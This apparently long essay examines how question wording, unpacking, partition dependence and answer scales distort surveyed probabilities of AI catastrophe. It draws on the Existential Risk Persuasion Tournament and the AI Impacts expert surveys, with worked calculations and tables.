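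Unpacking "no AI catastrophe" has the opposite effect. Suppose the question replaces it with three safe futures: AI progress stalls, safeguards hold, or things go well for some other reason. If their support adds up to 15, the probability of catastrophe falls back to 1.8/16.8, or 10.7%. A survey that lists many kinds of disaster but offers a single box for everything else unpacks only the catastrophe side.

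The 1994 version of support theory assumed that when a description names its parts, its support equals the sum of the parts' supports. In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky allowed the description's support to be lower than that sum. If naming all three catastrophes in one question gave them a combined support of 1.4 instead of 1.8, the answer would be 13.5%. If the forecaster were asked about each catastrophe separately, with a support of 9 for "everything else" each time, the total would be higher. The answers would be about 8%, 6% and 4%, which add up to roughly 19% before rounding.

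The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed that unpacking an outcome, or listing the specific ways it could happen, raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. The gap between the estimate for an outcome and the sum of the estimates for its parts was smaller when people judged frequencies and larger when the evidence was compatible with several of the outcomes. The effect of such evidence may matter for AI, where a jump in capabilities would make both misuse and loss of control look more likely.

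A high total for separately rated risks is a sign of unpacking only if the risks are mutually exclusive, because the probabilities of overlapping risks can correctly add up to more than the probability that at least one of them occurs.

### What people miss when a list is incomplete

If listing a cause raises the probability people assign to it, leaving it out should lower that probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiments. College students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each. The full version had six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh branch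 for all other problems.

Two more groups of students saw diagrams with three of the named causes removed. People who noticed that these causes were missing should have added their share to "all other problems". The researchers used the answers of people who saw the full diagram to calculate how much that branch should have received. They also repeated one of the comparisons with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

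| Who saw the shorter list | Causes removed | People | "Other" on the full list | "Other" expected | "Other" given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share into "other" in the first case and 28% in the second. Most of the rest went to the causes still on the list, such as the battery, whose share rose from 26% to 43% in the first case. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

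Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. In the study's own figures, the mechanics seem to have done a little better than that, moving 41% of the missing share into "other", but the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

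Every list of AI catastrophes is probably incomplete, because nobody knows all the ways AI could cause one. The "other" box has to cover the missing scenarios, and the fault-tree results suggest that people will assign it too little probability. Several participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues left it blank. Their answers might depend more on which scenarios the researchers thought to list than on how much of the danger lies outside the list.

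### The pull toward equal shares

The number of categories outcomes are divided into can influence the probabilities people give, even when the categories add no new information. This effect is called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

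Fox and Rottenstreich found in 2003 that the wording of a question can change how many possibilities it suggests. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two, yes and no, while asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports that in the original study, 49% of answers were exactly the equal share (such as 1/7) when the wording suggested one possibility per candidate (53 people), compared with 19% for the yes-or-no wording (41 people).

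The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. In another of the 2003 experiments, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the wording that suggested a field of candidates.

Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans online. They found the effect again, though weaker, for the recommendation letter and most of the other probability questions. They found no consistent support for the effect on one of the original questions, or for the claim that the wording changes which bets people accept. The effect on stated probabilities therefore seems real, but smaller than the first experiments suggested.

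A simple formula shows what it could do to a forecast of AI catastrophe. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a linear mix of the support for an outcome and a prior belief in equal shares. In a version with a single weight w for the equal shares,

stated probability = (1 − w) × underlying probability + w × (boxes for the outcome / all boxes).

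Suppose a forecaster's underlying probability of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and w, the weight the forecaster gives to an equal split across the boxes, is 10%. If the survey offers two boxes, "AI catastrophe" and "none", the forecaster answers 90% × 5% + 10% × 1/2 = 9.5% for catastrophe. If the survey splits the catastrophe into five mutually exclusive scenarios, five of the six boxes are catastrophes, and the forecaster's answers for those five add up to 90% × 5% + 10% × 5/6 = 12.8%.

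| Boxes offered | Equal share for catastrophe | Stated total, w = 10% | Stated total, w = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe / none | 1/2 | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| Five catastrophe scenarios / none | 5/6 | 12.8% | 28.5% |
| AI catastrophe / five safe futures | 1/6 | 6.2% | 8.5% |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same throughout the table, but with a weight of 30%, the stated risk ranges from 8.5% to 28.5% depending only on the boxes.

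A survey could estimate the weight w by giving different lists to similar groups. The first two totals differ by w/3, so a gap of 3.3 percentage points implies a weight of 10%, which can be used to recover the underlying 5%. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) develops a fuller correction that also allows for earlier answers influencing later ones. The simple calculation assumes that the longer list changes only the number of boxes, so it fails if the scenarios remind people of real dangers.

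A fixed weight also fits answers near zero badly. If w were 10% for everyone, nobody would answer the two-box question with less than 5%. Yet the 5th percentile of ESPAI answers was 0%, and the median skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues gave existential catastrophe 0.12%. A forecaster who gave that answer to a two-box question would need a weight below 0.24%. People who are confident that something won't happen presumably feel little pull toward equal shares.

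The same reasoning gives a rough check on the 11 mutually exclusive outcomes that Rosenberg and colleagues listed. The median skeptic gave at most 0.03% to any one route to extinction. If the pull added the same amount to every outcome, it added at most about 0.3 percentage points across all 11, so it explains very little of the skeptics' 7.6% total for the wider set of bad outcomes. The pull could still have been stronger for the outcomes involving low well-being, where the skeptics were less sure, and medians from 11 people can't rule that out.

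### Correcting neglect or creating inflation

A higher total after unpacking could mean that the list reminded people of something they had neglected, or that it led them to overestimate. Both are possible in the flood question. Someone who had forgotten that Californian earthquakes can cause floods should raise their forecast when reminded. But they should then raise their forecast for any flood at least as much, so the reminder can't justify giving a flood caused by an earthquake a higher probability than a flood from any cause.

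Inflation is the better explanation when the split adds no information. The two questions about Sunday describe the same event, and neither mentions a forgotten cause. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report that splitting one branch of a fault tree into two raised its perceived importance (*Fault Trees: Sensitivity of Estimated Failure Probabilities to Problem Representation*, 2012, a reprint of their 1978 article). Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, which suggests that the number of branches matters more than the amount of text.

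Estimates of deaths by cause can be checked against the true figures. In a study reported by Slovic and colleagues, students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated yearly deaths in the United States from 41 causes. When respondents estimated the eight rarest causes separately, including botulism, measles and fireworks, their average estimates added up to 883 deaths, about 16 times the true total of 54. When they estimated all diseases as a single category, their average estimate was about 89,000, roughly a twentieth of the true figure of about 1.7 million.

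AI catastrophes resemble both cases. Specific scenarios are mostly improbable and often dramatic, like botulism, so a long list of them could easily produce an inflated total. "AI catastrophe" is also a broad category whose less vivid members are easy to forget. Without a death toll for comparison, researchers can't establish whether the direct forecast or the sum of the scenario forecasts is closer to the truth. They can still test whether forecasters stand by the higher figure by showing them the sum after they have rated the scenarios, then asking again for the probability of any AI catastrophe. A forecaster who moves from 5% to 12% has accepted that the list included possibilities they had overlooked, while one who goes back to 5% has rejected the sum and needs to lower some of the scenario forecasts.

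## Answer scales and very small probabilities

An answer scale can be too coarse to record very small probabilities. If a survey accepts only whole percentages, someone who believes a scenario has a 0.01% chance (1 in 10,000) must enter either 0% or 1%. Since 0% suggests that the scenario is impossible, many people will presumably enter 1%, which is a hundred times what they believe.

On a single question, this error is less than one percentage point, but the error in the total grows with the number of questions. Suppose a survey describes 20 mutually exclusive AI catastrophes, and a forecaster believes that each has a 0.01% chance. The chance that one of them happens is 20 × 0.01% = 0.2%. The forecaster's answers add up to 20% if they enter 1% every time, and to 0% if they always enter 0%. To get the total right on average, people would have to enter 1% for one scenario in every hundred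 and 0% for the rest. In the experiments on unpacking, the list changed what people believed, but here it can inflate the total even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same.

Allowing decimals removes the rounding, but the format still matters. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a risk as smaller when they read it as a percentage ("5%") than as a frequency ("5 in every 100 people"). If this also holds when people produce numbers, they would need a higher percentage to express the same worry. Frequencies avoid decimals for risks below 1%, but with the "1 in X" format, some readers take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

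### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT shows what people forecast when they can enter numbers far below 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields related to existential risk. The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement work on AI risk.

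The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts in private, then discussed them online in teams, revised them and wrote up their reasons. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say and scored better the more accurate those predictions were.

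The main questions were nested by severity and by date. Participants estimated the probability of a catastrophe (over 10% of people dead within five years) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people alive) by 2030, 2050 and 2100, from particular causes and from any cause. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the medians below, which are all from superforecasters except those in the first row.

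| Cause | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Non-human causes, except pathogens | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
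| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also gives the medians for experts in all fields. They put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and of extinction by then at 6%.

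Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views over months of argument. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

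Later results haven't shown whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well on them overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that short-run accuracy had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower forecasts. In the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among 5 experts. But reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think, and nobody has shown that this skill is associated with accuracy over such long periods.

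### Why the causes don't add up to the total

The superforecasters' medians for separate causes add up to less than their medians for all causes combined. For catastrophe by 2100, the five causes in the table sum to 7.98%, against a total of 9.05%. For extinction by 2100, they sum to 0.47%, less than half the total of 1%. Overlaps between causes can't explain the shortfall, since they would push the sum above the total.

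Part of the gap could come from causes missing from the list. Hadshar's table has no row for climate change or for technologies other than AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. The main tournament had no extinction question about pathogens because the organizers' funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The pathogen figures come from a separate, later survey that most but not all participants answered.

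The medians for separate causes also don't have to add up to the median total, even if every forecaster is coherent. Suppose three people each worry most about a different cause, giving it 1% and the other two causes 0.01% each. Everyone's total is 1.02%, so that is also the median total. But each cause gets one answer of 1% and two of 0.01%, so its median is 0.01%, and the three medians sum to only 0.03%.

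Rounding may also contribute. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause is 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero, while their other extinction medians in the table are all below 1%. Some participants may have used 1% to mean "very unlikely" on the general question and thought harder about decimals on the specific ones. Testing this would require comparing each participant's answer to the general question with the sum of their answers to the specific ones.

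A similar check on the experts is even less informative, because the 3% for AI comes from 29 AI experts and the 6% for any cause comes from experts in every field.

### The spread of answers and the zeros

The medians don't show how widely the answers varied. Among the 88 superforecasters who gave a probability for AI extinction by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. In the published data for all participants, the middle 90% of nonzero answers ran from about 1 in a million to about 37%.

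On an ordinary chart, probabilities of 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion both look like zero. But with 8 billion people alive, the first implies an average of 8,000 deaths and the second less than one, so the difference could matter to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Seven of the 163 answers on AI extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. A zero could mean that the forecaster thinks extinction through AI is impossible, or only that the chance seemed too small to write out. Analysts have to decide how to treat these answers, and the choice matters most if they pool the forecasts with a geometric mean, because a single 0% makes the result zero even if nine other people answer 1%.

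| Treatment of the zero | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Drop it | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Replace it with 1 in a million | 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Replace it with 1 in a quadrillion | 1% | 0.9% | 0.05% |

Keeping the zero lets one forecaster determine the result regardless of the other nine answers, while dropping it removes the most skeptical forecaster from the sample. Replacing it makes the result depend on a number the analyst invented. The median avoids these problems, which is one reason to prefer it when forecasts include zeros.

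### One public, two formats

The XPT's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers in percentages were close to those of the tournament's participants. In a follow-up, the organizers gave members of the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

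| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X" | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction through AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both pairs of medians satisfy the rule for nested outcomes. The median for AI extinction is 40% of the total in one format and 50% in the other, so the ratio hardly changed even though the medians fell by a factor of more than half a million.

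The drop could have come from the new format, the added examples, or answering a second time, because the follow-up introduced all three at once. Separating these effects would take four groups, two answering in percent and two as "1 in X", with only one group in each format seeing the examples.

### Inflated percentages or misleading examples

One interpretation is that asking for percentages inflates estimates of small risks. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, favored something like this in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger thinks that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because few events in daily life are that rare. Karger's example was an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, expressed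 optimism about the risk of human extinction from AI, then put that risk at about 15%.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, writes that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked about them. If so, merely asking about extinction could raise the probability people give it.

Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, replied to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Grace argued that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be odd if those were confused attempts to enter tiny numbers. Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, and added that even if it proved common, the lower answers might not be more reliable. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts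 of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest.

Grace concedes that many of the ESPAI's 0% and 1% answers might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but argues that this would hardly affect the results. If a fifth of the researchers had entered 1% but meant almost 0%, correcting their answers would lower the survey's 16.2% mean by 0.2 percentage points and leave the 5% median unchanged. That defense works for a single question, but not for a sum over 20 scenarios, where such errors add up.

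The argument about 0% and 1% is weaker than it looks because it assumes that people start with a tiny number and round it. They might instead start with a sense that extinction is very unlikely and look for a number to match, and on a scale from 0 to 100, 5% could seem low enough. The comparison by amount of thought also has a problem, because people who already find AI dangerous have more reason to think about it. But misuse of the scale doesn't easily explain the wide spread of the researchers' answers. Percentage answers from the public also seem repeatable, though that may not mean much. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a separate survey of 395 Americans, found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years.

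The examples may also have pulled the answers down. Both "1 in X" medians are within a factor of three of the 1 in 10 million given for becoming president. When the researchers removed the least likely examples in another follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest probability left. Karger suggested that these people were either badly calibrated or trying to say the risk was very low. In the second case, their answers depend on which examples the researchers picked.

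Examples can also raise an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, but raised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000.

Another reason to distrust extremely low answers is that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose someone has an argument that puts AI extinction at 1 in 30 million, is 99.9% sure of the argument, and would put the risk at 1% if the argument were wrong. Their overall probability should be about 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000. That is 300 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Few survey respondents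 have an argument they could be 99.9% sure of.

Neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million seems to be a settled belief among the public. The institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters by September 2024, so it is unknown how far this applies to them. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% does show that they were willing to give answers below 1%.

### Asking about small risks

The simplest improvement is to accept decimals and show each answer as both a percentage and a ratio, so that someone who types 1% also sees "1 in 100" and can change it. Morris suggests asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as a lightning strike. A reader of Morris's post proposed asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, for example) and then narrowing it down. A survey that uses comparisons should spread them across the whole scale and vary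 them between respondents to measure how much they affect the answers.

Researchers can test these methods on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from stings. When Karger gave the interview, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had begun a large experiment of this kind, and forecasts from the first few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. Applying the results to extinction would require assuming that people misjudge its probability in the same way as that of accidents.

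## Asking different people different versions of a question

Extinction has no known rate to check answers against, but researchers can compare wordings by assigning them to different people at random. If the groups are large, they should hold a similar range of opinions, so a big gap between their answers probably comes from the wording. ESPAI uses this design for several of its questions, and some of the results contradict each other, though each respondent may have been consistent.

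*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. AI Impacts emailed them, offered them $50 each, and received responses from 2,778, or 15% of those it reached. To keep the survey short, it gave each person only some of the questions. Near the end, each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The any-cause version asked about "future AI advances" causing this. The loss-of-control version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the any-cause wording.

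| Version | People, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% | 15.7% | 5% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% | 20.5% | 10% |
| Any cause, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% | Not asked | Not asked |

Losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction or disempowerment, so the loss-of-control outcome can't be more likely than the any-cause outcome. Yet its mean estimate was higher and its median was twice as high in both years. Grace (2022) called the first of these results "weirdly more" than expected in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggests that it could be noise, or that people could have judged probability by how well the description fits, as in the Linda problem.

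### How much of the gap is chance

The medians make the gap look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. In 2023, 47% of the any-cause group gave 10% or more, which left the median at 5%. In the loss-of-control group the share was 51%, so the median was 10%. This four-point difference could be due to chance, since its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between random groups) is about 2.4 points.

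The means are better evidence. The 2023 gap is 19.4% − 16.2% = 3.2 points. The published standard deviations are 23 points for the any-cause group and 26 for the loss-of-control group, so the standard error of the gap is

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points.

The gap is 2.7 times that. If the wording made no difference, fewer than 1 in 100 surveys would show a gap this large in either direction. Even equal means would be incoherent, because the narrower outcome should have the lower mean.

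In 2022 the gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but only 149 people answered the any-cause version and 162 the loss-of-control version. The standard error was 2.7 points, and chance would produce a gap that large about 8 times in 100, so noise was a reasonable explanation until a much larger sample gave the same result. Averaging the two years, weighted by precision, gives a gap of 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1.

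The 100-year version doesn't have this problem. Its mean (14.4%) is 1.8 points below the any-cause mean (16.2%), which is the right direction, although chance could account for a difference of that size. Taken at face value, the two means imply that 89% of the total risk falls in the next century. Researchers may believe this, or many of them may have paid little attention to the deadline.

### What random assignment hides

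Nobody saw both the any-cause and the loss-of-control version, so the survey doesn't show that any particular respondent gave contradictory answers. A person who answered 20% for loss of control might have answered 25% for any cause. But because the versions were randomly assigned, the survey does show that the wording affected the group's average in a way it couldn't have if people's answers to these nested questions were coherent.

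One person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points, so a mean gap of 3.2 points means that at least 3% of respondents must give the narrower outcome a higher number when asked about it alone. The true share could be far larger. The averages would be the same if 10% of respondents were off by 32 points each or if nearly everyone were off by three or four.

Some of these people may have taken "inability to control" AI as given and estimated only how likely it is to end in extinction. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to humans losing control and a 25% chance to extinction or disempowerment if they do. The probability of both is 5%, but someone who reads the question this way would answer 25%. If everyone held these beliefs and expected no other route to extinction, 16% of the group reading the question this way would be enough to raise its mean by 3.2 points. The respondents' beliefs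 would then be coherent, but the survey would have averaged answers to two different questions.

Showing everyone both versions would resolve some of this, but people who notice the link may adjust one answer to fit the other. The survey would then not show how they answer when asked only once, as they are for most published estimates. A compromise would be to keep the separate groups and add another that sees both versions on one page.

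When ESPAI did ask the same person linked questions, some respondents contradicted themselves. Half of respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years, which should never fall as the period gets longer. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 206 of 2,752 people gave descending probabilities at least once. The team removed 555 such answers before the analysis. It also removed 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, all from people who had given descending ones elsewhere. These people had apparently treated the periods as if they didn't overlap and covered every possibility. Removing the answers was sensible, but it makes the published forecasts look more coherent than the raw ones.

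### The question everyone answered

Respondents also got an earlier question about advanced AI's effect on humanity. They were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for 2,704 people.

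| Long-run impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100% but the medians to only 75%, so coherence checks should use the means. The mean for "extremely bad" is 9%, while the any-cause mean is 16.2%. The 9% figure assumes that extremely capable AI gets built. That assumption should, if anything, raise the risk from AI, but the figure is much lower than the one without it.

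By the law of total probability, the overall risk is a weighted average of the risk in worlds with high-level machine intelligence and the risk in worlds without it. Suppose such AI has a 90% chance of ever existing, and write x for the risk in worlds without it. Then

16.2% = 90% × 9% + 10% × x, so x = 81%.

Researchers would have to believe that AI will probably destroy or disempower humanity if it *never* becomes able to do every job, though different assumptions would give different figures.

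| Chance that high-level machine intelligence ever exists | Risk needed in worlds without it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 153% (impossible) |

These calculations multiply group averages, which can mislead if the people who most expect high-level machine intelligence are also the most worried about it. Even then, each person's risk from worlds with such AI is the chance of such AI times the risk given such AI, so it can't exceed the risk given such AI. Averaged over everyone, it can't exceed 9%, so at least 7.2 of the 16.2 points must come from worlds where AI never reaches that level.

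That is hard to believe, and more likely the two questions measure different things. The any-cause version counts permanent disempowerment. On the five-way question, someone who expects AI to take over and treat people tolerably well might put that future under "on balance bad". If permanent disempowerment accounted for 7.2 of the 18 points in that category, there would be no contradiction.

The five-way format may also have lowered the number. If people start by giving each option an equal share, "extremely bad" starts at 20% when there are five categories and at 50% when the only options are that it happens or doesn't. If people's answers were pulled an average of 24% of the way from their underlying estimate toward the equal share, an underlying 5.5% would become 9% on the five-way question and 16.2% on the any-cause version. The pull would have to vary a lot between people, though, because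 a uniform 24% pull would put every any-cause answer at 12% or higher, and at least half of that group answered 5% or less.

The contradiction was smaller in 2022 than in 2023. In 2022 the mean for "extremely bad" was 14% and the any-cause mean was 15.7%. If high-level machine intelligence had a 90% chance of arriving, these means would be consistent with a risk of only 31% in worlds without it. By 2023 the "extremely bad" mean had dropped by five points, while the any-cause mean had hardly moved. AI Impacts changed the order of the questions between the two surveys, and in 2023 about half of respondents rated their concern about problems such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. It also invited authors from four more venues, but their opinions were similar to those of the other respondents.

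Grace and colleagues take the similar medians as a sign that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people had in mind were extinction or permanent disempowerment. The means support this interpretation less strongly. Two questions can both have a median of 5% even if the people above the median answer them very differently.

Unlike the split wordings, this comparison could be made person by person, because almost everyone answered both questions and AI Impacts has published the anonymized data. Most respondents also said when they expect high-level machine intelligence. Suppose someone gives it a 90% chance of existing within 40 years and gives extremely bad outcomes a 2% chance if it exists. The overall risk could then be at most 90% × 2% + 10% = 11.8%, even if AI were certain to cause extinction in the remaining 10% of cases. If that person answered 20% to the any-cause version, either the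 answers contradict each other or the person distinguishes between "extremely bad" and "extinction or disempowerment". The test would have to allow for some discrepancy, because people answered the timing question on the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

### Two dates for the same machines

ESPAI's largest contradiction is between its forecasts for tasks and its forecasts for occupations. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast dates for occupations are decades later than those for tasks.

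| Year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates come from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, but the gap is just as clear in the raw answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the median probability within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

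Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. That can't explain much by itself, because a respondent who expected no automation after a disruption would have to give disruption a chance of about 93% to get from 30% down to 2%. The question about occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may bring obstacles to mind that "every task" doesn't. This would be the unpacking effect raising the probability people give to "not yet". People may also have imagined hospitals actually replacing their surgeons, although the question told them to consider only what is feasible.

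Whether respondents supplied probabilities or years also affected their forecasts. Half gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years group and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group. In 2022 the figures were 46 and 29 years.

Medians provide an exact test of whether the two formats agree. If the median answer for when the chance reaches 50% is 20 years, then half of people answered 20 years or less, and those people must give at least a 50% chance to "within 20 years". The median probability for 20 years should therefore be 50%. In Adamczewski's figures, the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance, but the fixed-years group gave a median probability of 30% for 20 years. Nobody knows which format is more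 accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

These gaps affect any forecast of catastrophe that starts with a date for advanced AI. Someone might think catastrophe has a 10% chance once machines can do everything, and use the survey for the chance that such machines arrive within 20 years. They would get 3% from the question about tasks and 0.2% from the question about occupations. People mostly use the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Adamczewski proposes combining the two into a single forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This makes it harder to pick the more convenient date, but it averages two answers that can't both be right.

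### The critics and Grace's defense

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. Dietterich told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected in particular to those that assume high-level machine intelligence will be built. On this view, almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

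The concern is reasonable, but the results don't fit it well. The question with that assumption produced the lowest mean of the four questions about extinction or similar outcomes. The results also don't fit well with Tim van Erven's complaint that the questions named no mechanism, since the version that did name one, loss of control, produced the highest mean. More specific questions might well be better, but they wouldn't necessarily get less alarming answers.

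Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. The contradictions support that doubt, because a researcher who had worked out separate probabilities for misuse, loss of control and other routes to catastrophe would be unlikely to give a different total when the question mentioned one of them. Grace doesn't claim much precision either, and the AI Impacts FAQ lists inconsistent predictions among the survey's main weaknesses and recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. Grace argues that they are worth collecting because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the survey shows otherwise.

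Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the survey for leaving out conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation. Authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But those who did respond gave similar answers, with 59% giving "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents.

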